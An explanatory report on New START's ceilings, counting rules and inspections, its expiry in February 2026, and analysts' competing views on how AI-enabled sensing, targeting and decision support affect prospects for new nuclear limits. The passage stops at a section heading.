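# Nuclear arms control after New START and the effect of military AI

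## What New START limited and how it was checked

New START was a treaty between the United States and Russia that limited their strategic nuclear weapons, the long-range weapons each can use to strike the other's territory. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in Prague on 8 April 2010. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 and expired on 5 February 2026, with no successor. It covered heavy bombers, submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), and intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which launch from silos or trucks.

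Agreements of this kind date back to the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) in 1972, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). The 1991 START I treaty went further by requiring both countries to dismantle weapons. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, according to *Good to Know*, an explainer on the political science site Good Authority. A 2002 treaty lowered the warhead ceiling to 2,200 but added no verification of its own, according to *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026). START I's inspections ended when the treaty lapsed in December 2009, so the negotiators of New START wanted to restore inspections as well as lower the limits. General Kevin Chilton, who then led U.S. Strategic Command, told Congress in June 2010 that without the treaty "we have no insight into what they're doing".

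### The three limits

The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* set three limits and gave both sides seven years to meet them. The right-hand column below shows Russia's figures from one of its last declarations, as reported in the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*.

| Ceiling | What counted toward it | Russia, 1 March 2022 |
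|---|---|---|
| 1,550 deployed warheads | Every re-entry vehicle on a deployed missile, plus one warhead per deployed heavy bomber | 1,474 |
| 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Every deployed ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber | 526 |
| 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers | Every silo, mobile launcher and submarine launch tube, loaded or empty, plus every heavy bomber equipped for nuclear weapons | 761 |

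New START counted a warhead as deployed if it sat on a missile ready for use or if the treaty's rules attributed it to a bomber. For missiles, the two sides counted the actual number of re-entry vehicles, the cones that each carry one warhead back down through the atmosphere. A missile with three re-entry vehicles therefore counted as three warheads.

Under New START's counting rule, each bomber counted as one warhead, no matter how many it actually carried. This considerably understates bomber weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* puts the number of nuclear weapons available for US bombers at up to 800. But the United States took its bombers off alert in 1992 and put their weapons in storage, so the aircraft normally carried no nuclear weapons to count.

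The ceiling of 800 was meant to stop either side from keeping a large stock of empty launchers that it could fill quickly if it left the treaty. To comply, the United States converted four launch tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines to non-nuclear status.

Each side could arrange its forces as it liked within the ceilings, and the two made different choices. Russia's 2022 figures average nearly three warheads per delivery system, while each of the 400 deployed US ICBMs carries one. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage, shorter-range (non-strategic) weapons or missile defences, and it did not cover some of Russia's newer systems, such as a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

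### How each side checked the other

*The Benefits and Challenges of Active Monitoring* (Brotz, Fernandez and DeLand, 2013), written by three engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, sorts the treaty's verification into three methods: monitoring from a distance, exchanging declarations, and inspecting sites in person. The declarations came first because inspectors needed something to compare with what they saw.

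At the start, each government gave the other a database listing the types and numbers of its strategic weapons, the bases they were assigned to, and the coordinates of those bases. Each also provided scale diagrams of the sites. Diagrams of silo bases showed each silo, and diagrams of bases with truck-mounted missiles showed the shelters and the main roads between them. The two sides kept the coordinates and diagrams from the public unless both agreed to release them.

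Each side then updated the data every six months. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), each update had to include the overall warhead total, the warhead totals for ICBMs and for SLBMs, and the number of warheads on deployed missiles at each base.

Between updates, each side had to notify the other when a missile moved or changed from deployed to non-deployed. They sent these notifications through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a pair of government offices set up for such messages. A reader of the notifications could also follow small changes in the warhead count from week to week. For example, if a submarine went into long-term maintenance and its missiles were removed, the warheads on those missiles left the deployed total too.

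The two sides used unique identifiers, in effect serial numbers, to tell one missile from another, but warheads had none. Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, each country marked its own missiles and bombers, choosing the method and the size of the mark, and could never change the mark afterwards. It put a missile's mark on the first stage, on the launch canister if there was one, and on or beside the launcher once the missile was in place.

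Each side could make 18 on-site inspections a year. Up to ten were Type One inspections, at working missile, submarine and bomber bases, where inspectors checked deployed weapons and counted warheads. The other eight were Type Two inspections, at sites such as storage depots, repair plants, test ranges and closed bases, where they confirmed the number of non-deployed weapons or checked that destroyed or converted launchers were out of use.

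The inspectors' equipment listed in the annex was simple and included measuring tapes, flashlights, magnetic compasses, pocket calculators and neutron detectors. The annex barred inspectors from taking photographs themselves. If something looked odd, the escort from the host country put a measuring stick against it, photographed it with the host's camera and printed copies for both sides' records.

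Telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight, was a smaller part of the system. The two sides shared it only by mutual agreement, for equal numbers of launches and at most five a year. Telemetry shows how a missile performs, which none of the three ceilings restricted, so it did little to help check the counts.

All of this depended on national technical means, a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. Satellites passed over all the time, while inspectors visited for only a few days a year. In Article X, each side promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or hide things from them. Each could still use its normal cover and concealment at ICBM bases and put weapons under weather shelters. The promise dates from 1972, and keeping it sometimes meant putting things on display. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) describes how a country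 scrapping a heavy bomber cut up the fuselage and left the pieces in the open for at least 60 days so that satellites could see them.

### One missile, from factory to inspection

Russia's RS-24, for example, is an ICBM that travels in a sealed canister and can be carried by truck. Each missile came under the treaty when it first left the factory. By then Russia had put the same identifying number on the first stage and the canister, and it sent that number to the United States. Once the canister left the plant where workers loaded it, both sides treated it as containing a missile until Russia launched the missile or removed it for elimination.

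At this stage the missile was non-deployed and counted toward none of the three ceilings, since the ceiling of 800 applied to launchers and not to spare missiles. But Russia could keep it only at certain kinds of site, and could have it in transit between them for no more than 30 days at a time.

When a crew at a Russian ICBM base loaded a missile onto a truck launcher, Russia's total of deployed missiles and bombers rose by one. If the missile carried three re-entry vehicles, the warhead total rose by three. The launcher total stayed the same because it already included the empty truck. Russia reported the change, and the three warheads appeared in the base's figure at the next six-monthly update.

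Some months later a US team landed at an agreed point of entry. It had four hours after arrival to name the site it wanted to see, which gave the Russians little time to rearrange anything. When the team reached the base, the Russians had to declare how many re-entry vehicles each deployed missile there carried. The Americans picked a missile only after hearing this declaration. If they picked this RS-24, they read its identifier, compared it with the database, and looked at its front end to confirm that it carried three re-entry vehicles.

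Ten such checks a year, assuming no visits to bomber bases, would cover about one in fifty of the 526 missiles and bombers that Russia declared in March 2022. The checks were still worth doing because Russia could not know which missile the Americans would choose. If Russia had secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and the inspectors chose at random, the probability of catching at least one of them in ten checks would have been 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Twenty checks over two years would have raised that to 88 percent. Cheating on two or three missiles would very likely have gone unnoticed, but a few extra warheads on top of 1,550 change little. The State Department also says that the risk of exposure during an inspection discourages false declarations.

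### The checking ended before the limits did

Both countries met the ceilings by the February 2018 deadline. Verification later ended in stages, while both countries still said they accepted the limits.

Inspections stopped first, in 2020, when the two governments agreed to suspend them because of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired, Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it by five years, but inspections did not restart. In 2022 Russia refused to readmit the inspectors, complaining that its own inspectors did not have equal access in the United States, and in November it called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission in Egypt, as the Arms Control Association reported. In January 2023 the US government told Congress that it could no longer certify Russian compliance.

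The data exchanges stopped next. On 28 February 2023 Russia formally told the United States that it was suspending the treaty, and it stopped sending treaty notifications the same day. Putin tied any return to an end of US support for Ukraine and to the inclusion of Britain and France in arms control talks. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded by withholding its own data update that March and its own notifications from June. Advance notice of missile launches continued because a separate 1988 agreement requires it. Russia also said that it would stay within the treaty's limits.

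For the last three years of the treaty, the United States had to judge Russian compliance mainly from a distance. In its January 2025 report, the State Department assessed "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the limits during 2024. It was much less sure of the exact number of warheads, judging that Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number at times. The department did not certify that Russia was in compliance, but it did not find a threat to US national security.

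The two judgements differ because satellites can detect warheads being added to hundreds of missiles, but not one extra warhead under a single missile's nose fairing. The larger effort takes months of visible work, as missiles have to come out of service and submarines have to return to port in turn. The lost inspections had covered the small additions that satellites miss, though the State Department added that even a full return to data exchanges and inspections would have left some uncertainty about the precise number.

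Dodge (2025), in *Next Steps in Arms Control?*, criticized a State Department official's remark that there was no evidence of Russian noncompliance, calling such a claim "wholly misleading" if the United States cannot monitor compliance. This criticism seems right for the warhead count, since a lack of evidence means little when nobody can check. It applies less to the January 2025 finding, which states the small uncertainty openly and expresses confidence only about large changes. The Federation of American Scientists notes that even the suspicion of a small excess came from national technical means, so remote monitoring was evidently detecting something.

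The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It could not be extended again because its text allowed only one extension, which Biden and Putin had already used. Six days later, Russia said it would keep to the ceilings as long as the United States did, but there are no inspections or data exchanges to verify compliance. Both countries could upload stored warheads, meaning add them to missiles that now carry fewer than they can hold. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that their deployed arsenals could nearly double if both loaded as many warheads as possible, which it considers highly unlikely. Some of the US government's own reporting duties also ended with the treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't* lists several that the Senate had tied to the life of the treaty, including a yearly certification that US satellites and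 other sensors could adequately monitor Russian compliance.

Nuclear limits have outlasted their legal basis before, for a while, when both governments found them useful. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, signed in 1979, but the two sides observed it until 1986 without being legally bound to. Many accounts therefore simplify a little when they describe New START's expiry as the end of treaty limits that had stood since 1972.

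### What the limits were for

The aim of nuclear arms control is usually called strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first in a crisis or by building more weapons in peacetime. Specialists call the first part crisis stability and the second arms-race stability, and either can exist without the other.

Crisis stability depends on whether a first strike could succeed. A counterforce attack targets the enemy's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. Countries protect against it with second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. If both sides have this capability, neither has a reason to rush to strike first.

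Putting several warheads on each missile can make it advantageous to strike first. Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, all in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys 50 silos and has no missiles left, while the victim still has 50. With three warheads per missile, the attacker can target all 100 silos with 67 missiles and keep 33 in reserve. Both sides know that striking first is now an advantage, so in a crisis each must worry that it will lose its whole force if it waits. Good Authority describes this as pressure to "use or lose" the weapons, and it is why START II, a 1993 treaty that never took effect, would have banned multiple warheads.

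New START had no such ban. It capped the number of warheads that could take part in a first strike and otherwise left both sides to protect their forces as they chose, mainly by putting missiles where an attacker cannot find them, on submarines at sea or on mobile trucks. Most of the value of a submarine on patrol is that its location is unknown, unlike that of a silo.

Arms-race stability is more about planning. A government that does not know how many weapons its rival will have in ten years tends to assume a high number and build accordingly, which leads the rival to do the same. A ceiling backed by regular data lets both governments plan around the same figure. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the United States and Russia both designed their current modernization programmes assuming the other would stay at New START levels.

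### Where AI comes in

New START has no provisions on artificial intelligence, and its counting and inspection rules would work the same way whether or not militaries used AI. AI matters to arms control because it may change how many weapons a country thinks it needs. Whether that makes new limits harder to agree on and keep depends on how militaries use AI in three tasks.

One use of AI is to make a first pass through satellite imagery, because satellites collect far more than analysts can look through. Morić and Korda show an example from Dyagilevo, an air base in Russia's Ryazan region, where a program picked out the aircraft on the ground and sorted airplanes from helicopters. It used satellite images made with synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud. Morić and Korda want to use such tools to count bombers for a future agreement. A military that could find missile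 trucks hidden in a forest the same way could threaten the other side's second strike.

After finding a weapon, an attacker still has to work out how to hit it, which is called targeting. A truck-mounted missile that a satellite saw twenty minutes ago has since moved. A targeting program might use that last sighting to work out which roads the truck could have reached, rank the likely hiding places and match each to a weapon within range. If it did this fast enough, a counterforce attack on mobile missiles would start to look practical.

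The last task is decision support, in which software sorts warnings, assesses situations or proposes options to human commanders. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn, direct and restrain nuclear forces. For example, if a satellite detects the heat of a missile launch, a program could compare the report with radar tracks and earlier false alarms, then estimate for the officer on duty how likely the attack is to be real. The officer has a few minutes at most, so an accurate estimate could prevent a sensor fault from leading to war, while an inaccurate one could help start a war if the officer trusted it.

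## Four views of what AI does to nuclear limits

Analysts disagree about how military AI affects the prospects for a new nuclear agreement. Some think it makes limits harder to agree on and keep, while others think it makes them easier. Many attribute the deadlock to politics and think AI plays little or no part. Others want an agreement to restrict AI as well as weapons. Most writers hold parts of more than one view, so it helps to know which premises each depends on.

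### AI makes limits harder

This argument runs in five steps.

1. Second-strike capability depends on keeping some missiles hidden.
2. AI-enabled sensing helps a rival find those missiles.
3. A country that fears for its hidden missiles builds more of them, so that enough will survive.
4. It also becomes more secretive, because anything it tells the rival could narrow the search.
5. A ceiling on weapons forbids the building and verification forbids the secrecy, so the country has two reasons to refuse a treaty, or to leave one.

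Fetter and Sankaran (2024) connect the first three steps in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*. They argue that several new technologies together could allow persistent tracking of submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, "weakening deterrence and catalyzing an arms race". *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020) explains the arms race by noting that building more nuclear weapons is one way to offset a rival's better tracking. A 2023 paper from NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, argues that better sensors, guidance and data processing together challenge the core assumptions of both deterrence and arms control.

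The step about secrecy comes from research on why arms control is so rare. According to the national security publication War on the Rocks, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman point out that states need some transparency to judge whether a rival is complying, but the same information can expose military weaknesses. Better sensors could worsen this transparency–security trade-off, since a rival can learn more from a small disclosure by combining it with everything else it collects.

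Edward Geist, a nuclear security researcher at the think tank RAND, argued in a World Economic Forum article (2018) that leaders who believe AI has exposed their forces may decide that they will lose if they hesitate, even if their missiles cannot actually be found.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more pessimistic, for a different reason. He focuses mostly on AI that does engineering, which he expects could make satellites, underwater drones and missile interceptors much cheaper to design and build by the mid-2030s. The country with the best AI could then afford enough of them to find and destroy nearly all of a rival's weapons and shoot down the rest. The rival could respond with more silos and submarines, but if each one cost more than the weapons needed to defeat it, this would only delay the loss of its deterrent.

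In FPRI's account, the threatened country has a reason to avoid limits because it wants more weapons. Pimpale instead expects the leading country to refuse a treaty that capped satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, because only the threatened country, which is behind, would benefit. Pimpale's account also depends on a forecast of engineering costs that nobody can check yet, whereas the claim about tracking is at least partly testable today.

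### AI makes limits easier

Other analysts look at much the same satellites and software and see a way around the dispute that ended New START's inspections.

1. Governments will not sign limits that they cannot check.
2. Russia will not admit inspectors, so a treaty that depends on them is out of reach for now.
3. Satellites can see silos, bombers, submarines in port and trucks at their bases, and AI can help sort the images.
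4. Two governments that agree to put their weapons on view for each other's satellites can therefore check a limit on launchers without sending anyone.

The main proponents, Morić and Korda, propose an interim agreement that would keep New START's ceilings in place using "cooperative technical means", their term for steps states take to expose their weapons to each other's remote sensors. Much of their case is that governments could accept such an agreement. It could be informal, so it wouldn't need a ratification vote in the US Senate. There are physical limits to what a camera in orbit can see, which limits the risk of revealing other secrets. Commercial satellite images would also let a government publicly accuse a violator without revealing how good its own secret satellites are.

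They concede that their system would at first be less likely to catch cheating than one with inspectors, but they claim it would catch any build-up large enough to matter. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) gives the example of researchers outside government who discovered large fields of new missile silos in China in 2021. This is good evidence that a country can no longer hide silo construction, but much weaker evidence that it can't hide weapons that move.

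AI has a supporting role in Morić and Korda's proposal. Software counts aircraft and flags unusual activity at storage sites, but the proposal depends mostly on satellites and on each government's willingness to open a silo door at the agreed time. A more accurate summary of this view might be that satellites make limits easier, with some help from AI.

One objection is that analysts need background knowledge to interpret the images. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, says that on-site inspections helped US intelligence understand Russian forces and how they are organized. If so, analysts first learned some of what they now recognize from above through inspectors on the ground, and that knowledge will go out of date as Russia changes its forces.

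### AI is secondary

Many arms control specialists explain the lack of a new treaty without mentioning AI at all. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. A government signs limits when it expects to do better with them than without them.
2. The United States wants limits that cover all Russian warheads and bring in China. China is in the middle of a build-up and sees little to gain from talks. Russia and China both object to US missile defences. None of the three has offered the others enough to change their minds.
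3. These disputes did not begin with AI and would not end if militaries stopped using it.

Albertson (2026), in *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires*, argues that the main obstacle is that Washington has not decided what it wants a treaty to achieve. A treaty that let China build up to American levels would still leave the United States facing two large nuclear rivals at once. A treaty that stopped the Chinese build-up would solve that problem, but Albertson thinks it is unrealistic given what China would ask for in return. He sees a similar problem with non-strategic weapons, because Russia has many more of them than the United States and would want large concessions in return for one-sided cuts. He also notes that the United States and Russia failed to negotiate a successor in New START's fifteen years. Much of that period came before the recent surge in AI, which supports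 the claim that the main obstacle was something other than AI.

RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) also names China's refusal as a central obstacle, along with the US wish to be able to confront Russia and China at the same time while still handling smaller adversaries such as North Korea. Haggag (2026), in *Reflections on the challenges of systemic disruption*, expects that wish to drive a new arms race and the end of the data exchanges to lead to more worst-case planning.

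Missile defence can weaken a second strike, because a country with a working shield could attack first and then shoot down the few missiles its victim had left. Dan Smith writes in his introduction to the 2025 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that an effective shield would free its owner from the constraint of deterrence, and that the prospect of one is already leading rivals to invest in ways around it. Those rivals have an obvious reason not to accept a ceiling on their missiles.

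A more hawkish group blames Moscow. *Three Truths About the End of New START*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists the agreements that Russia has violated, suspended or left since 2010. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, concludes that the United States was right to let the treaty lapse because Putin's offer to keep to the limits for another year came without verification. Schneider and Albertson want different things from arms control, but both attribute its troubles to what governments have done.

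Neither Albertson's article nor RAND's mentions AI. They show that the deadlock can be plausibly explained without it, but not that AI's effect is small. Showing that would require establishing that the rivalry and the build-ups do not come partly from fear of better sensors. This is harder to establish because RAND expects the United States to invest in weapons that are more accurate against mobile targets. But RAND also thinks that Washington and Moscow are more confident in their second strikes than they were in the Cold War. If that is right, fear of detection is not yet a strong motive for either of them.

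### AI itself needs limits

The remaining view is less about whether AI blocks a treaty than about what a treaty would be worth if it left AI out.

1. Ceilings on missiles and warheads reduce danger to the extent that the danger comes from their numbers.
2. More of the danger now comes from the software used for targeting and decision support.
3. Two countries could therefore respect every ceiling in New START while their software made war between them more likely.

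Smith, one of the clearest exponents of this view, writes that in the coming arms race "the old largely numerical formulas of arms control will no longer suffice". He told the German broadcaster DW that the race would be "as much about the software as about the hardware". In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) argues that governments can no longer deal with AI and nuclear war separately. He worries that commanders under pressure will too readily trust the options an algorithm gives them.

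The most widely supported rule is that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) found that existing initiatives focus on this kind of human control and that no framework deals specifically with AI in nuclear systems. Kimball considers the rule necessary but not enough, since AI can still distort the information the human uses to decide.

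Proposals to go further differ widely in what they would restrict. Kimball wants new caps on arsenals and rules on the use of AI, including a formal commitment to human control, automated "firebreaks" to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation, regular reports by military officials and independent audits. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is much more ambitious. It considers whether safeguards built into AI hardware could support guarantees that one country's AI development will not undermine another's nuclear deterrent. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that AI companies can now change global security faster than governments can write rules. An agreement between defence ministries alone might therefore miss much of what matters.

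The Strategist's *Bring back arms control* (2025), from an Australian policy site, sums up the practical problem as "What do you count, and how do you control it?" NIPP (2026), the US National Institute for Public Policy, considers the attempt a "category error". It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, not a class of weapon, and that countries compete over the computing power, chip factories and skilled people behind it. This is a serious objection to any plan to cap AI the way New START capped missiles. It has less force against Kimball's proposals, since a rule that humans must decide on nuclear use doesn't require counting anything. But it would be difficult for one country to know whether another was keeping that rule.

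### Which views fit together

AI can make nuclear limits harder in some ways and easier in others. NTI (2025) lists new vulnerabilities of nuclear forces among the risks of AI and related technologies, and "new pathways to cooperative security" among the opportunities. According to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), research on new technology and verification had concentrated almost entirely on the gains in transparency and neglected the security risks. Morić and Korda therefore differ from Fetter and Sankaran partly because they study different effects. Whether a treaty could provide the transparency without the security risks depends on its details, such as whether it counts trucks while they are parked at base or requires disclosing their positions in the field.

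Some of the remedies conflict. Pimpale suggests that a treaty might cap satellite constellations, while Morić and Korda's plan works better with more satellites. Kimball's rules don't restrict satellites and would be compatible with that plan. Morić and Korda expect arms control to address the military use of AI eventually, and see their agreement as an interim measure.

The fear that AI will expose hidden forces is probably the best reason for restricting it, but also a reason to expect restrictions to fail. If AI offers a large military advantage, the country that is ahead will not want to give it up. NIPP argues from the leader's side that China is behind in several important areas and would benefit from slowing everyone else down. War on the Rocks notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and equally vulnerable. Rivals may not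 accept this in an AI race that one country might win for good.

People who think politics matters most can accept much of what the others say. Morić and Korda call the framework behind verification "largely political". Kimball blames the Trump administration for failing to engage constructively with either Russia or China since the treaty expired. The sharper disagreement is over what to negotiate first. In a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Albertson (2026) warns that unrealistic preconditions can kill talks at the start. He means demands that China take part, but a demand for AI rules could have the same effect. He also argues that a new US-Russian treaty should focus on inspections and information sharing rather than numerical limits. This is nearly the reverse of Morić and Korda's plan, which keeps the limits and gives up the inspections. For the next few months,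 though, all three want much the same things: data exchanges, notifications and a promise by the US and Russia not to interfere with each other's satellites.

Political and technological causes are also hard to separate. If China is building more missiles partly because it fears that American sensors can find the ones it has, its build-up would look like a political obstacle to a treaty, but AI would be part of the reason for it. Morić and Korda expect Beijing to become more willing to talk as it grows more confident that its forces would survive an attack. By the same logic, better American detection would delay that willingness.

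### Deterrence survives, with dangerous periods

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, do not fit neatly into any of the four groups. In a March 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, they argued that AI will probably not end second-strike capability. They said an attacker would have to find every submarine and truck carrying nuclear missiles at nearly the same time, without being able to rehearse, while the defender could respond with cheap measures such as decoys and netting over roads.

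They still expect a good deal of trouble. A country that feels less secure will disperse its launchers and build more warheads and decoys, which is an arms race even if deterrence holds. It may also drive its missile trucks faster or let lower-ranking officers order a launch, and both raise the risk of an accident. They worry most about periods in which one country's AI improves faster than its rival can adapt. Such a period could begin without the rival noticing, because other countries can watch a missile shield being built but may see no sign that an intelligence agency has better software for analyzing data it already collects.

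Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore reject the claim that AI will leave a country's forces open to a disarming strike, but accept that fear of detection leads to more weapons. Their view of limits is thus closer to Fetter and Sankaran's than their optimism about deterrence might suggest. They still urge governments to "double down on arms control dialogues".

They also describe an older dispute that affects how much detection is enough to cause alarm. Many academics think a first strike that misses even a few missiles is pointless, because those few could still destroy cities. US policy has long favored damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If governments think this way, a rival would want more weapons once AI could find noticeably more of its missiles than before, even if it could not find them all.

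### Where the views part

Most of these disagreements turn on questions that evidence can at least narrow.

1. Can AI-enabled sensing find hidden nuclear forces? Pimpale's argument needs nearly complete success. Fetter and Sankaran's needs only enough to frighten the country that owns them.
2. Does the information that a country gives for verification help an attacker? If it does, the openness that Morić and Korda want has a military price.
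3. Can satellites count launchers without inspectors, including launchers whose owner would like to hide a few?
4. Can anyone count warheads, or the weapons that New START left out? Washington wants all Russian warheads covered, so a reliable count of launchers might not be enough to get a treaty.
5. Does decision support create dangers that a ceiling on weapons does not reach? Smith and Kimball think so, and their case for going beyond numbers depends heavily on it.
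6. Would the United States, Russia and China sign new limits if AI were not an issue? If they would still refuse, Albertson and RAND have identified the main obstacle.
7. Can negotiators define a restriction on AI that each side could check and that the leading country would accept?

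## Can AI-enabled sensing find hidden nuclear forces?

The best-known argument that nuclear weapons are getting harder to hide is older than the recent surge in AI. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that new technology was making it harder for countries to hide and protect their arsenals. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, notes that the two political scientists had questioned the accepted view of deterrence more than ten years earlier, in "The End of MAD?" (MAD is mutual assured destruction).

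Countries have long protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them, for instance by putting missiles in underground concrete silos, or by hiding them. Lieber wrote in an abstract that better accuracy had undercut hardening and that "a revolution in remote sensing" had undercut concealment. Lieber and Press concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal, so their argument about sensors was also an argument against lower limits.

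The accuracy claim is mostly about silos. Most of the disagreement since 2017 has been about the sensing claim, which concerns missile trucks and submarines.

### Silos

Satellites can photograph crews digging a missile silo, and under New START the United States and Russia told each other where their silos were. A silo protects its missile through strength rather than secrecy, and only a very close hit will destroy it.

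Weapons planners measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the aim point within which half of all warheads land. Suppose a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a lethal radius R. If misses scatter randomly around the aim point, the chance that one working warhead destroys the silo is 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²). If R is 200 metres, that chance is 50 percent with a CEP of 200 metres, 94 percent with a CEP of 100 metres, and more than 99.9 percent with a CEP of 50 metres.

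A more accurate weapon also needs less explosive power. The lethal radius grows with the cube root of the yield, so an attacker who halves the CEP can use a warhead one-eighth as powerful and have the same odds of destroying the target. Pimpale, citing Lieber and Press, expects errors of a few metres to allow very small warheads with little or no fallout. He puts the possible death toll at tens of thousands instead of millions, and worries that leaders would then be less reluctant to strike.

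AI adds little to the search for missile silos, because attackers already know where they are. Their number still protects them, as does the chance that their owner will launch the missiles before the attacking warheads arrive.

### Missiles on trucks

Russia and China both put some of their long-range missiles on large trucks. Crews can park under netting or bridges, in tunnels or in forest, and move in short bursts at night or under heavy cloud. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's truck-mounted missiles even though it controlled the air.

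Satellite cameras have improved greatly since then, but they still need daylight and a fairly clear sky. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that these conditions hold for about 30 percent of all hours over land. They also checked a year of hourly weather data for two US submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that cameras could have seen all four at once less than 1 percent of the time. They conclude that even continuous photography from space should not seriously threaten nuclear forces.

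Synthetic aperture radar works at night and through cloud. It combines the echoes that a satellite collects as it moves along its orbit, which produces an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. It works well on parked vehicles but blurs or misplaces moving ones. Ground moving target indication (GMTI) detects objects whose motion shifts the frequency of their radar echoes, so it loses a truck as soon as the truck stops. To follow one launcher through a night of short drives, a network of satellites has to switch between the two techniques and match the parked truck in the radar image to the moving dot in the GMTI data.

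Detecting moving vehicles by radar, known as ground moving target indication (GMTI), is especially hard from orbit. The satellite moves at about 7.5 kilometres per second, nearly 700 times as fast as a truck travelling at 40 km/h, so the truck's motion changes the echo very little. Still, Fetter and Sankaran report that the Canadian satellite RADARSAT-2 could detect passenger vehicles moving as slowly as 8 km/h.

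38 North's *SAR Imagery Reveals the Presence of Concealed Submarine* (2020) reports that commercial radar images showed an experimental missile submarine under an awning at North Korea's Sinpo shipyard. North Korea had built the awning over a dock, hiding the submarine from satellite cameras. Radar passes through many coverings that block a camera, but a fine metal mesh reflects it, so wire netting might have hidden the submarine better. The analysts also knew which dock to look at, an advantage they would not have when searching for a missile truck in a forest.

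A launcher's escorts may be easier to find than the launcher. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) points out that a mobile missile needs a guard force with its own vehicles. Most countries also keep the warhead crew apart from the launch crew, which adds radio traffic. A rival can listen to the radios and follow the vehicles with drones, satellites or hacked security cameras.

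### What AI adds to the search

The simplest use of AI is to sort images. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that countries probably have plenty of pictures to train the software on, since China parades its launchers through Beijing.

Even accurate software will produce many false alarms when launchers are rare. Suppose a region contains 100 launchers and 99,900 other objects of about the right size. A program that recognizes 99 percent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else would flag 99 launchers and 999 other objects, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. Analysts could easily check a thousand images in peacetime, but in a crisis many of the launchers would have moved before the analysts finished.

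Combining data from different sensors greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose a second sensor, such as a receiver that listens for convoy radios, has the same error rates as the first. If the military acts only when both agree, it still finds 98 of the 100 launchers, with about ten false alarms. This works only if the two sensors make mistakes independently, and a decoy truck with the right shape and a radio could fool both.

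AI might also predict where a launcher will go next from the roads that can carry it and its crew's past behavior, but this depends on crews having habits. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023) argues that research on the subject implicitly assumes that countries operate their mobile missiles poorly, and so vastly underestimates how hard they are to track. A crew that chose its routes and stopping times at random would give the software much less to learn from, though the crew would still need roads and fuel.

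### Why delay matters

If a launcher drives off at 40 km/h in an unknown direction after a satellite sees it, the area where it could be grows with the square of the time since the sighting. Winter-Levy said that in most unclassified models, the attacker responds by bombarding the whole area with nuclear warheads. The figures in the last column below are based on the assumption that one warhead destroys any launcher within 4 kilometres, and they don't include the overlap needed to avoid gaps.

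| Time since last sighting | Distance it could have driven | Area it could be in | Warheads to cover the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 sq km | 3 |
| 15 minutes | 10 km | 314 sq km | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,257 sq km | 25 |
| 60 minutes | 40 km | 5,027 sq km | 100 |

The delay includes the time needed to process the image, decide and give the order, plus the missile's flight time. A land-based missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. If it can't change its aim in flight, even a perfect and instant sighting leaves the attacker in the third row of the table. Pimpale notes that a submarine-launched missile on a low, fast path could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes, which would greatly reduce the problem when the target launchers are within reach of the sea.

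These areas are upper limits, because heavy trucks mostly keep to roads. Winter-Levy thinks that AI could shrink the area to attack by orders of magnitude. If software could rule out nine-tenths of the circle, the attacker would need two or three warheads instead of 25 after half an hour. But all of them would miss if the software had ruled out the wrong part. The defender could also respond simply by driving faster, because increasing a truck's speed from 40 to 60 km/h more than doubles the area.

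### The satellites that exist

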